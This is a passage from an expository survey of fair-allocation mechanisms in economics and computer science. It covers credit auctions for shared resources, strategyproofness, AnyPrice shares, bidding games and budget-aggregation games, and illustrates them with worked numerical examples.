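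The following example shows why strategyproofness reduces efficiency. For each unit of utility, agent 1 needs all of the first resource and half of the second, while agent 2 needs three fifths of the first and all of the second. The best fair allocation gives them utilities of 4/7 and 5/7 and uses up both resources. But if agent 1 claims to need three fifths of the second resource instead of half, the best fair allocation for these reports gives her a utility of 5/8, which is more than 4/7.

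Lou and Luo's rule, Corrected Resource Balancing, gives both agents 5/8 whether or not agent 1 lies. It finds the allocation by balancing the use of the two resources, but leaves one agent's contribution out of each side of the balance so that no agent can gain by shifting the balance. In this example, this correction leaves one sixteenth of the second resource unused and lowers the total from 9/7 to 5/4, a loss of just under 3%.

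With two resources, the correction lowers total utility by at most 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Since the total is always at least 1, the fair-ratio is at most 1 + 1/n. Lou and Luo also prove that every deterministic rule with the same fairness properties that is both strategyproof and Pareto efficient has a fair-ratio of at least 1 + 1/(9n + 6). Requiring strategyproofness therefore always pushes the fair-ratio above 1, but for a hundred agents it need not exceed 1.01. The best earlier rule had a fair-ratio of about 1.268 in large groups.

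With three or more resources, the efficiency loss does not shrink as the number of agents grows. Every strategyproof rule that satisfies the sharing incentive has a fair-ratio of exactly m. Giving each agent 1/n of every resource is just as good in the worst case, because it always yields a total of at least 1 and no allocation yields more than m. Random allocation does not help if the sharing incentive must hold for every outcome of the draw.

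## Needs that last, correlated values and guarantees over shorter periods

Most guarantees for indivisible items, including Csóka's for the credit auction, depend on the opponents not knowing which rounds an agent wants. Suppose the telescope lab with a share of 0.1 can use only every tenth night, and the other labs know this. Over 1,000 nights, they have 900 credits and 100 nights to block, so they can bid 9 credits on each. The lab has 100 credits and can win at most 11 of these nights, hardly more than the 10 it would get from a lottery. If its useful nights came at random, it could secure about 65% of them in the long run.

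Real needs often violate the assumption that rounds are independent. An experiment may take a month, and one good night for observing often follows another. Both weaken the guarantees. But a computing job that does not run today can often run tomorrow, which makes better guarantees possible.

### Needs that last several rounds

Banerjee and colleagues study agents who need the item for several rounds in a row. In every round, each agent draws a duration and a per-round value. She gets this value only if she holds the item for the whole duration, and nobody can interrupt her once she has it. If she doesn't get the item at once, the need disappears and she draws a new one in the next round. The draws are still independent, but a single win can keep the item from the others for several rounds.

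An agent's ideal utility becomes the best long-run average she could get without competitors if she may hold the item at most a fraction α of the time. She should not always use her full share, because a long use can get in the way of her own later needs. Suppose her share is 0.1. In 5% of rounds she needs the item for one round, at a value of 1, and in another 5% she needs it for two rounds, at 0.01 per round. The longer use is worth 0.02 in total, but it also occupies the item in the next round, when she has a 5% chance of a need worth 1, so she gives up 0.05 on average. She does better to skip the longer uses, even though she then holds the item in only 5% of rounds, half her share.

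An ordinary first-price auction protects a lab badly when the others can book many nights at once. Suppose the other labs book the telescope for 30 nights at a time, at 1 credit per night, whenever it is free. Their credits last for about 900 of the 1,000 nights, and during that time the telescope comes free only about 30 times. A lab that needs one night in ten, for a single night each time, can use about 3 of those 30 openings and 10 of the last 100 nights, so it gets about 13 of the 100 nights it wants.

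Banerjee and colleagues therefore add a reserve price of r credits per round, which is the minimum bid for any request that lasts more than one round. The highest bid per round wins, and the winner pays that bid for every round of her request. The agent's strategy is to bid exactly r per round whenever she would have requested the item without competitors.

This secures the same fraction of her ideal utility as a fixed bid of r does when needs last one round, so r = 2 again secures one half. The others pay at least r for every round in which they keep the item from her, so they can block her in at most (1 − α)T/r rounds. Each credit she spends buys the same expected utility, however long her needs last, because the others cannot tell which of her needs a request is for. The error per round is of order k/√T, where k is the longest possible duration.

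The reserve price also leaves rounds unused. If every request lasts several rounds and the reserve is 2, the agents' credits can pay for only half of the rounds.

Nevertheless, no mechanism without money can guarantee everyone more than one half. The proof uses an example in which each of n labs occasionally needs the telescope for k nights in a row. On any night, a lab develops a new need with probability 1/(k(n − 1) + 1), so a lab on its own would use the telescope 1/n of the time. To give all labs their ideal utility, the telescope would have to be busy every night. But needs that arise while another lab is using it are lost, so after each use it stands idle until a new need arises. With many labs and long uses, this wait is about as long as the use itself. With ten labs and uses of 30 nights, the telescope is busy 53% of the time, and the figure approaches one half as both numbers grow.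 When needs last one night, the corresponding limit is 63%.

The guarantee also extends to several identical items, such as five microscopes, if no agent needs more than one at a time. With L items there are LT credits in total, and an agent's ideal utility is defined by letting her hold an item in at most a fraction αL of rounds. To block her, the others have to occupy all L items and pay r for each, so they can still block her in at most (1 − α)T/r rounds. For a share of 0.1, five items and a reserve of 2, the proof guarantees her 50% of her ideal utility. A cruder count, which also treats the rounds in which she is already using an item as blocked, would give only 30%. With r = 2 − α, the guaranteed fraction is 1/(2 − α) for any number of items.

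Turn-taking by past wins needs a similar repair. Fikioris and colleagues have the rule reject any request for several rounds that would bring the agent's total above αT/r rounds. With r = 2, this again secures one half. Unlike in the single-round version, the organisers must know T in advance, and the guarantee holds only at the end.

### Values that depend on earlier rounds

The same work by Fikioris and colleagues covers agents whose needs last one round but whose values are correlated over time. Each agent has a hidden state, such as "supernova visible" or "nothing to observe", which changes between rounds with fixed probabilities. Each state has its own value distribution.

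A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how quickly the agent's past becomes irrelevant. It is the smallest value, over all pairs of states, of the probability of moving from the first state to the second divided by the second state's long-run frequency. One can think of γ as the probability that, in a given round, the process draws a new state from the long-run frequencies regardless of the past. The past then matters for about 1/γ rounds. If γ = 1, rounds are independent, and if γ = 0, some state can never directly follow another.

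The table is for a lab with a share of 0.1 that can use one night in ten. Each night, the lab's state is redrawn with probability γ and otherwise stays the same. The table gives the fraction of its ideal utility that the lab can provably secure under turn-taking, and an upper limit on the fraction any strategy could secure under that rule.

| γ | Average run of useful nights | Secured | Upper limit |
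|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 19% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 10% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 22 | 10% | 13% |

The upper limit comes from a simple strategy the opponents can use. When the lab wins a night, they can guess that the next few nights are also useful to it. The win also lowers the lab's priority, so the opponents can take the next nine nights. By the time the lab has priority again, its run of useful nights is often over. For an agent with a small share, each win leads her to lose about 1/γ further useful nights, which limits her to γ/(1 + γ) of her ideal utility.

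If the agent requests the item in every round in which she wants it, the proved guarantee for a small share is only γ²/(1 + γ). It falls with the square of γ because the opponents can block her good rounds and leave her the poor ones.

Requesting the item less often helps when γ is small. She then has fewer wins, so she has priority more often when she does ask. If she acts as if her share were α/2, she secures

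γ(1 + γ) / (4 + 2γ)

of her ideal utility for any share. This is always at least γ/4, so for small shares it is within a constant factor of the upper limit.

She can also hide her state by making requests equally likely in every state. For the lab in the table, this means requesting the telescope every night. The lab then wins about a tenth of all nights, and the others learn nothing about which nights it can use. It secures 10% of its ideal utility however slowly its state changes, which gives the guarantees in the last two rows of the table. This is no better than a lottery, but when useful nights come in long runs, the upper limit shows that no strategy could do much better under this rule.

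For runs of intermediate length, the proved guarantees are only about half of the upper limits, so it isn't clear how much correlation reduces what an agent can secure.

### Jobs that can wait

In the models so far, a need is lost if it is not met immediately. This assumption suits observing a supernova, but not most computing jobs. Lin and colleagues consider n equal agents who share a server that can process one job per round. Each agent receives one new job per round, with a random value that only she knows. Unprocessed jobs stay in her queue, and each expires with probability δ at the end of each round.

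An agent's high-valued jobs are the best 1/n of her jobs, and her ideal utility is their value if the server could process each of them immediately. A planner who could see all the queues would pick a random agent among those with at least one high-valued job and process her best one. Let λ be the expected number of high-valued jobs this policy processes per round. Every agent gets at least a fraction λ of her ideal utility, and no policy can guarantee everyone more, because an agent's other jobs may be worthless.

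If jobs expire at once (δ = 1), λ is the familiar 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. It rises as jobs last longer, because jobs left over from a busy round can fill a quiet one. Lin and colleagues have no general formula for λ, but one can calculate it numerically. In a large group over many rounds, λ is about 72% when half of the waiting jobs expire each round, 85% when a tenth do, and 95% when a hundredth do. It approaches 1 as δ goes to 0. A lottery for access to the server would do far worse. With 200 agents and δ = 0.1, it would give an agent whose only valuable jobs are the best 1/200 at most 5% of her ideal utility.

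The mechanism that Lin and colleagues published in October 2026 secures the fraction λ without information about the queues. It adapts the method of compensation between agents, using running balances instead of money.

1. In each round, the agents report in a fixed order how many high-valued jobs they have waiting.
2. After each report, the organisers estimate how it changes the number of high-valued jobs that every other agent can expect to have processed, and enter the change in a balance for that pair of agents.
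3. An agent whose net harm to any other agent exceeds a limit must report zero until her balance has recovered.
4. The server goes to a random agent among those who reported at least one job, and she chooses which job to run.

The agents never report their value distributions. Every agent receives a high-valued job with probability 1/n per round, whatever her distribution, so the organisers can simulate honest queues knowing only n and δ.

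As with virtual payments, an honest agent rarely reaches a limit. She secures a fraction λ of her ideal utility, minus a total loss of order √(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the highest possible value is 1, her ideal utility is at most T/n, so the bound is useful only when T is well above n³, which for ten agents means well over 1,000 rounds.

A report can affect the queues for a long time, so in step 2 the organisers estimate its effect from two simulations of the future. One starts from the agent's actual report and the other from a randomly drawn honest one, and both use the same random arrivals, expiries and draws for the server. The number of jobs by which the simulations differ falls on average by at least a fraction δ per round. With δ = 0.1, a difference of ten jobs falls below one on average after 22 rounds. Once the simulations agree, they stay identical, so the organisers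 can stop. If the size of reports is capped, the average amount of calculation per round is of order n² and does not grow with T.

An agent can secure this level by reporting honestly, but honest reporting need not be an equilibrium. As with competitive subsidies, an agent with few valuable jobs may gain by asking for less, because the others' queues then clear faster.

### Why learning from past bids is not enough

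An agent who values all wins equally can secure her share by bidding one credit in every round. But she may win all her rounds at the start and then have no credits left, which is a problem for an advertiser who wants wins throughout a campaign. An agent may also not know how many credits the others have, and therefore what a fair price per round would be.

She could let an algorithm learn how to bid. Many learning algorithms have a no-regret guarantee, which means that in the long run she does about as well as the best fixed strategy, such as a fixed bid, would have done if the others had bid exactly as they did. But the others might have bid differently if she had. Suppose she and a rival each have 500 credits for 1,000 rounds, and the rival bids 2 credits for as long as it can. If she bids slightly more, she wins almost 250 rounds before her credits run out. The rival then wins the next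 250, and nobody has credits for the last 500. If the rival's bids had stayed the same, a tiny fixed bid would have won her only those last 500 rounds. In fact it would have won her 750, because the rival would have spent all its credits in the first 250.

A competitor who knows how such an algorithm works can exploit it by choosing bids that mislead it. In their work on budgeted auctions, Fikioris and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can exploit buyers who use standard no-regret algorithms. Without budgets, a stronger guarantee called no swap regret limits a competitor's gain to what it could get by openly committing to a strategy in advance. Nobody has found a counterpart for agents with budgets.

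### Winning steadily

The algorithm that Fikioris and colleagues proposed in February 2026 takes a different approach. It does not compare past bids at all. An agent with share α starts with a bid of α credits and changes it after every round by the rule

next bid = current bid + (α − payment) / √T,

where her payment is zero if she lost. If T is 10,000 and α is 0.1, her bid rises by 0.001 after a loss and falls by 0.009 after a win at a price of 1 credit. At that price, her bid stays level on average if she wins one round in ten.

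Summed over all rounds, the rule makes her total payment αT plus √T times her first bid minus her last. Her bids start at α and never fall below it, so she pays at most αT and cannot overspend.

The earlier guarantee of at least αT − 3√T wins, whatever the others do, comes to 700 of the 1,000 wins due to her in this example. The opponents can predict every bid she makes but gain little from it. Winning in the rounds when her bid is slightly lower gives them about √T extra wins at most, and pushing her bid far from 1 credit gives them about 2√T.

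This guarantee covers only the total. If all the agents in a first-price auction use the algorithm, they also win steadily. After an initial period of order √T · log T rounds, every bid differs from 1 credit by at most a small multiple of 1/√T. Over any stretch of τ rounds from then on, an agent's payments equal ατ plus √T times the change in her bid. This second term is at most a constant. She pays about 1 credit per win, so she wins about ατ rounds. For stretches of up to about √T rounds, her shortfall is at most a constant that does not grow with T.

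The initial period is unavoidable with this rule, because bids start low. In the example, the agent's bid takes 900 rounds to rise from 0.1 to 1 even if she loses every time.

The proved constants are large. If the smallest share is 0.1, an agent with that share may fall short by up to 186 wins, so the bound guarantees it nothing over stretches of fewer than 1,860 rounds. The proof also requires 1/√T to be at most the fifth power of the smallest share, divided by 667. With a smallest share of 0.1, T must be more than 4 × 10¹⁵ rounds. The result therefore describes how the bids settle in the limit, and can't be used to predict how evenly ten labs would share a telescope over a few years.

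With equal budgets, the pattern is much simpler and the proof does not need such small steps. Once the bids are close together, a win lowers the winner's bid below everybody else's, and she has to wait until all the others have won. The agents therefore take turns in a fixed order without having agreed to. With unequal shares, wins cannot always be spaced so evenly. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, even a central planner could not let the agents win exactly every second, third and sixth round, because the first two agents would eventually be due in the same round.

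## One-time allocation: dividing fixed goods and funding common projects

In a repeated process, good and bad luck average out over many rounds. Heirs dividing an estate have only one allocation, and each may know exactly what the others want. If two agents with equal shares divide one indivisible good, one of them gets nothing, so no allocation gives both agents half of the good's value, or even a small fraction of that half. A coin toss gives each agent half on average, but the loser still gets nothing. A guarantee for the final outcome must therefore be set below the proportional level.

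### The AnyPrice share

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, propose a target called the AnyPrice share. Imagine that an opponent sets a price for every good, and that the prices sum to 1. An agent with a share of α has a budget of α and buys the most valuable bundle she can afford. Her AnyPrice share is the value she can always afford, whatever prices the opponent chooses:

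min over prices [ max of v(S) over bundles S that cost at most α ],

where v(S) is the sum of her values for the goods in S. If there is only one good, its price is 1. An agent with a share of one half cannot afford it, so her AnyPrice share is 0.

Suppose an agent with a share of 2/5 values four goods at 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the first good costs at most 2/5, she buys it. If it costs more, the other three cost less than 3/5 together, so she can afford the cheapest two. Either way she gets at least 2. The opponent can hold her to exactly 2 by setting prices in proportion to her values, so her AnyPrice share is 2, which equals the proportional level. With a share of 1/2, her AnyPrice share would still be 2, but the proportional level would be 2.5. With a share of 1/5, her AnyPrice share would be 0, because the opponent could price every good at 1/4.

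The AnyPrice share can be defined equivalently without prices. The agent chooses a lottery over bundles in which each good appears with probability at most α. Her AnyPrice share is the highest value she can guarantee for every bundle that might be drawn. In the example, she draws the first good with probability 2/5 and each pair of the other goods with probability 1/5. Each of these bundles is worth 2, and each good appears with probability 2/5.

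With two agents, some allocation always gives each agent their AnyPrice share. With three or more, such an allocation may not exist, even if the shares are equal, so in general only a fraction of each share can be guaranteed.

### A bidding game with one set of goods

Babaioff and colleagues show that an agent can secure such a fraction on her own in a bidding game. Each agent's budget equals her share. In every round, the highest bidder takes as many of the remaining goods as she likes and can afford, and pays her bid for each. The game ends when no goods are left.

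A natural strategy is for the agent to bid her value. With her values scaled to sum to 1, she bids the value of the best remaining good in each round and takes that good if she wins. Her opponents then pay at least as much for each good they take as it is worth to her. Their budgets total 1 − α, so they cannot take goods worth more than 1 − α to her while she bids this way.

If she can bid her value until all the goods are gone, she ends up with at least α. Otherwise, she reaches a round in which the best remaining good is worth more than the rest of her budget. That good and the ones she already holds are then worth more than α together. If no single good is worth more than α, she must already hold at least one, and each good she holds is worth at least as much as the one she cannot afford. She therefore holds goods worth more than α/2.

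If some goods are worth more than α to her, she caps her values at the largest level z that equals α times the sum of the capped values, and bids as if the capped values were her true ones. This guarantees her at least z/2. Since z is at least her AnyPrice share, she gets at least half of that share.

To secure three fifths, she bids more aggressively for valuable goods. Let A be her AnyPrice share.

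1. While some remaining good is worth at least 3A/5, she bids her whole budget and takes that good if she wins.
2. After that, while the two best remaining goods are together worth at least 3A/5, she bids half her budget and takes both if she wins.
3. If she has still won nothing, she turns to the remaining goods with her full budget and a refined version of bidding her value.

She reaches her target if she wins in either of the first two stages. If she does not, the proof uses the definition with random bundles, all of which are worth at least A at the start. It splits every bundle that is still intact into two parts worth at least 2A/5 each, which is possible because no two remaining goods are worth 3A/5 together. A bundle that lost only one good, and lost it in the second stage, still provides one such part. A good taken in the first stage therefore removes up to twice as many parts as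 one taken in the second, but the opponents also paid twice as much for it, so the supply of parts shrinks no faster than the total budget.

Half her budget would therefore still give her an AnyPrice share of at least 2A/5 in the remaining goods. With her whole budget, she can use the refined strategy to secure one and a half times this amount, or 3A/5. If she instead bid her value in the third stage, she would secure only 8A/15.

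In the example with four goods, she can secure her full AnyPrice share of 2. She first bids her whole budget of 2/5 for the good worth 2. If her opponents take it, they have at most 1/5 left. She then bids 1/5 for each of two small goods. The opponents can match this once and take one good, which leaves her the other two.

Another strategy secures a fraction 1/(2 − α) of the AnyPrice share, which is more than three fifths when α is above one third. The best fixed bid in the repeated auction secures the same fraction of ideal utility, although ideal utility and the AnyPrice share are quite different benchmarks.

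### What exists but cannot be secured

If every agent has a strategy that secures some target, an allocation that meets all the targets must exist, because all the agents could use their strategies at once. The converse is false. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*, prove that an allocation can give every agent her full AnyPrice share if the shares sum to at most 1 − ε and none is larger than

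ε² / (2048 · ln(8/ε)).

With ε = 0.05, no agent may have a share above about one in 4.2 million, so the result applies only to very large groups.

They also give an example in which an agent cannot secure her AnyPrice share in the bidding game, however large the group is. There are k large goods worth 10 each and 2k small ones worth 1 each. The agent has a share of 1/k, and her AnyPrice share is 12, the value of one large good and two small ones. In units where her budget is 32, each of her k opponents has 30, and the shares sum to less than 0.95.

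The opponents bid 21 for each of the first k/2 large goods and 27 for each of the rest. If the agent buys a large good in the first half, she has at most 11 left. Her opponents then bid 12 for the remaining large goods and 6 for the small ones, so she can afford only one small good. If she buys a large good in the second half, she has at most 5 left and the opponents bid 3 for the small goods, so she can again afford only one. If she never buys a large good, she can get at most ten small ones at a price of 3. Her total value is therefore at most 11.

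For equal shares, too, the best known existence result guarantees more than the three fifths that an agent can secure in the bidding game in large groups. Babaioff and colleagues show that a simple procedure gives each of n agents at least 2n/(3n − 1) of her AnyPrice share, or 69% for ten agents. Akrami, Ashuri and Mehlhorn (2026), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Simultaneous Share-Based and Envy-Based Guarantees*, obtain the same fraction while also ensuring that if an agent envies another's bundle, removing a single good from it would end her envy. But whoever runs these procedures has to know all the agents' values, whereas in the bidding game each agent needs to know only her own.

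### When agents disagree about what is fair

The AnyPrice share is one of many ways to turn a share into a target, and an agent may prefer another that gives her a higher target. Babaioff and Feige (2024), in *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, call a share notion feasible if, for every group, some allocation gives each agent at least her target. Csóka's universally feasible targets meet the corresponding condition for repeated allocation. No feasible notion is best for every agent, but Babaioff and Feige prove that every agent can get at least half of her target under the feasible notion she prefers, even if each agent prefers a different one.

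The analysis starts from a limit on what any feasible notion can guarantee. If an agent has a share of 0.3, two others could have the same share and the same values. A feasible notion must guarantee all three the same amount, so it cannot guarantee more than the value of the least valuable bundle in the best division of the goods into three, which is called the maximin share for three agents. In general, the limit for a share of α is the maximin share for k agents, where k is 1/α rounded down. An agent with more than half of the total share has k = 1, so a feasible notion may guarantee her everything, because only one agent at a time can have such a share.

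An example with two identical goods shows that agents cannot always each get more than half of what their preferred notions guarantee. Suppose the agents have shares of 0.51 and 0.49. The first prefers a notion that guarantees everything to any agent with a share above one half. The second prefers one that guarantees the maximin share for two agents, here one good, to any agent with a share of at least 0.35. Both notions are feasible. If the second agent gets nothing, she has none of what her notion guarantees, and if she gets a good, the first agent has at most half of the goods. Babaioff and Feige show that the bound of one half also holds when all shares are small.

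The result is stated in terms of which allocations exist, but its proof gives each agent a strategy. In a version of the bidding game where the winner of each round takes one good, an agent can secure half of the limit, and therefore half of any feasible notion, whatever the others do.

An agent with more than half the budget uses the strategy that is optimal when all the other agents are treated as a single opponent. Except at certain threshold budgets, the values the two sides can secure add up to the value of all the goods, so the side with the larger budget can secure at least half. Calculating this strategy exactly is computationally hard, but approximating it well is feasible.

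An agent with a smaller share has some slack, because her budget is more than 1/(k + 1) of the total and she needs at most 1/(2k) of the value. She can still fail if she bids her full value for each good. Suppose her share is 0.4, so that k = 2 and she needs one quarter of the value, and several goods are worth slightly less than that. If she pays full value for one, she has about 0.15 left and cannot bid the value of a second. Babaioff and Feige have her bid 1/6 instead, which leaves enough for another bid of 1/6.

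A lottery can't always be fair both on average and in every outcome. Suppose there is one good, and the agents' shares are again 0.51 and 0.49. To guarantee that every outcome gives the first agent some positive fraction of the value set by her fairness notion, the organisers must always give her the good, so the second agent's expected value is 0. The conflict is much milder with many agents who have equal shares. Ezra and Garbuz show that a lottery can then give each agent her proportional level on average and, with probability approaching 1 as the group grows, her full maximin share.

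### Why random values allow a better guarantee

A lab with a share of 0.1 wants 100 of 1,000 telescope nights, each a fixed good, and everybody knows which 100. An opponent can price those nights at 0.01 each and the rest at 0, so the lab can afford only 10. Its AnyPrice share is therefore 10 nights, which it can secure in the bidding game by bidding 0.01 for each night it wants. In general, an agent who wants a fraction 1/n of the goods may get only about 1/n of the goods it wants, far below the 63% that Lin and colleagues give for random, independent values.

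The gap has two causes, both of which also arise in repeated allocation. Opponents who know which nights the lab wants can spend their entire budgets blocking those nights, and all the labs may want the same nights. How much there is to share depends on how independent the agents' preferences are, and keeping her preferences private helps an agent secure her part against hostile opponents.

### Projects that everyone can use

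Agents no longer compete for goods when the money pays for something shared. In *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, Becker, Fries and colleagues (2026) study a city that divides its budget for public projects among its citizens. Each citizen decides how to spend her part and cares only about the total each project receives. The parts are equal in the basic model but can differ, for example if some agents represent larger groups.

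Becker and colleagues call a citizen's security level her individual fair share. As in the credit auctions, every equilibrium gives her at least this much.

If her utility is linear, meaning that each unit of money spent on project x is worth v_x to her, her best plan is to put her whole part into her favourite project. The worst the others can do is to spend everything on the project she values least. With a part α of the budget, she therefore secures

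α · (highest v_x) + (1 − α) · (lowest v_x).

If at least one project is worthless to her, this is a fraction α of the most she could get from the whole budget. Proportional bidding secures the same fraction in the divisible market, but there the others reduce what her credits buy. Here the most they can do is spend their own money on things she does not want, because they cannot outbid her or take away what she has funded.

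With other preferences, a citizen's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose a citizen with a tenth of the budget needs a road and a bridge equally, so her utility depends only on whichever gets less money. If she splits her money evenly, she is guaranteed a tenth of her highest possible utility. But if she knew the others were spending everything on the road, she could put her whole share into the bridge and get twice as much. For preferences of this kind, all equilibria lead to the same overall spending. Becker and colleagues show how to compute it efficiently, so a city could advise each citizen how to spend her share.

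Shared benefit also creates a new inefficiency, because citizens ignore what their spending does for others. Suppose two citizens each control half of a budget of 1. Each has a favourite project that is worth 1 per unit to her and nothing to the other, and a third project is worth 0.9 per unit to each of them. In the only equilibrium, each pays for her own favourite and gets 0.5, which is exactly what she can secure. If both paid for the third project, each would get 0.9.
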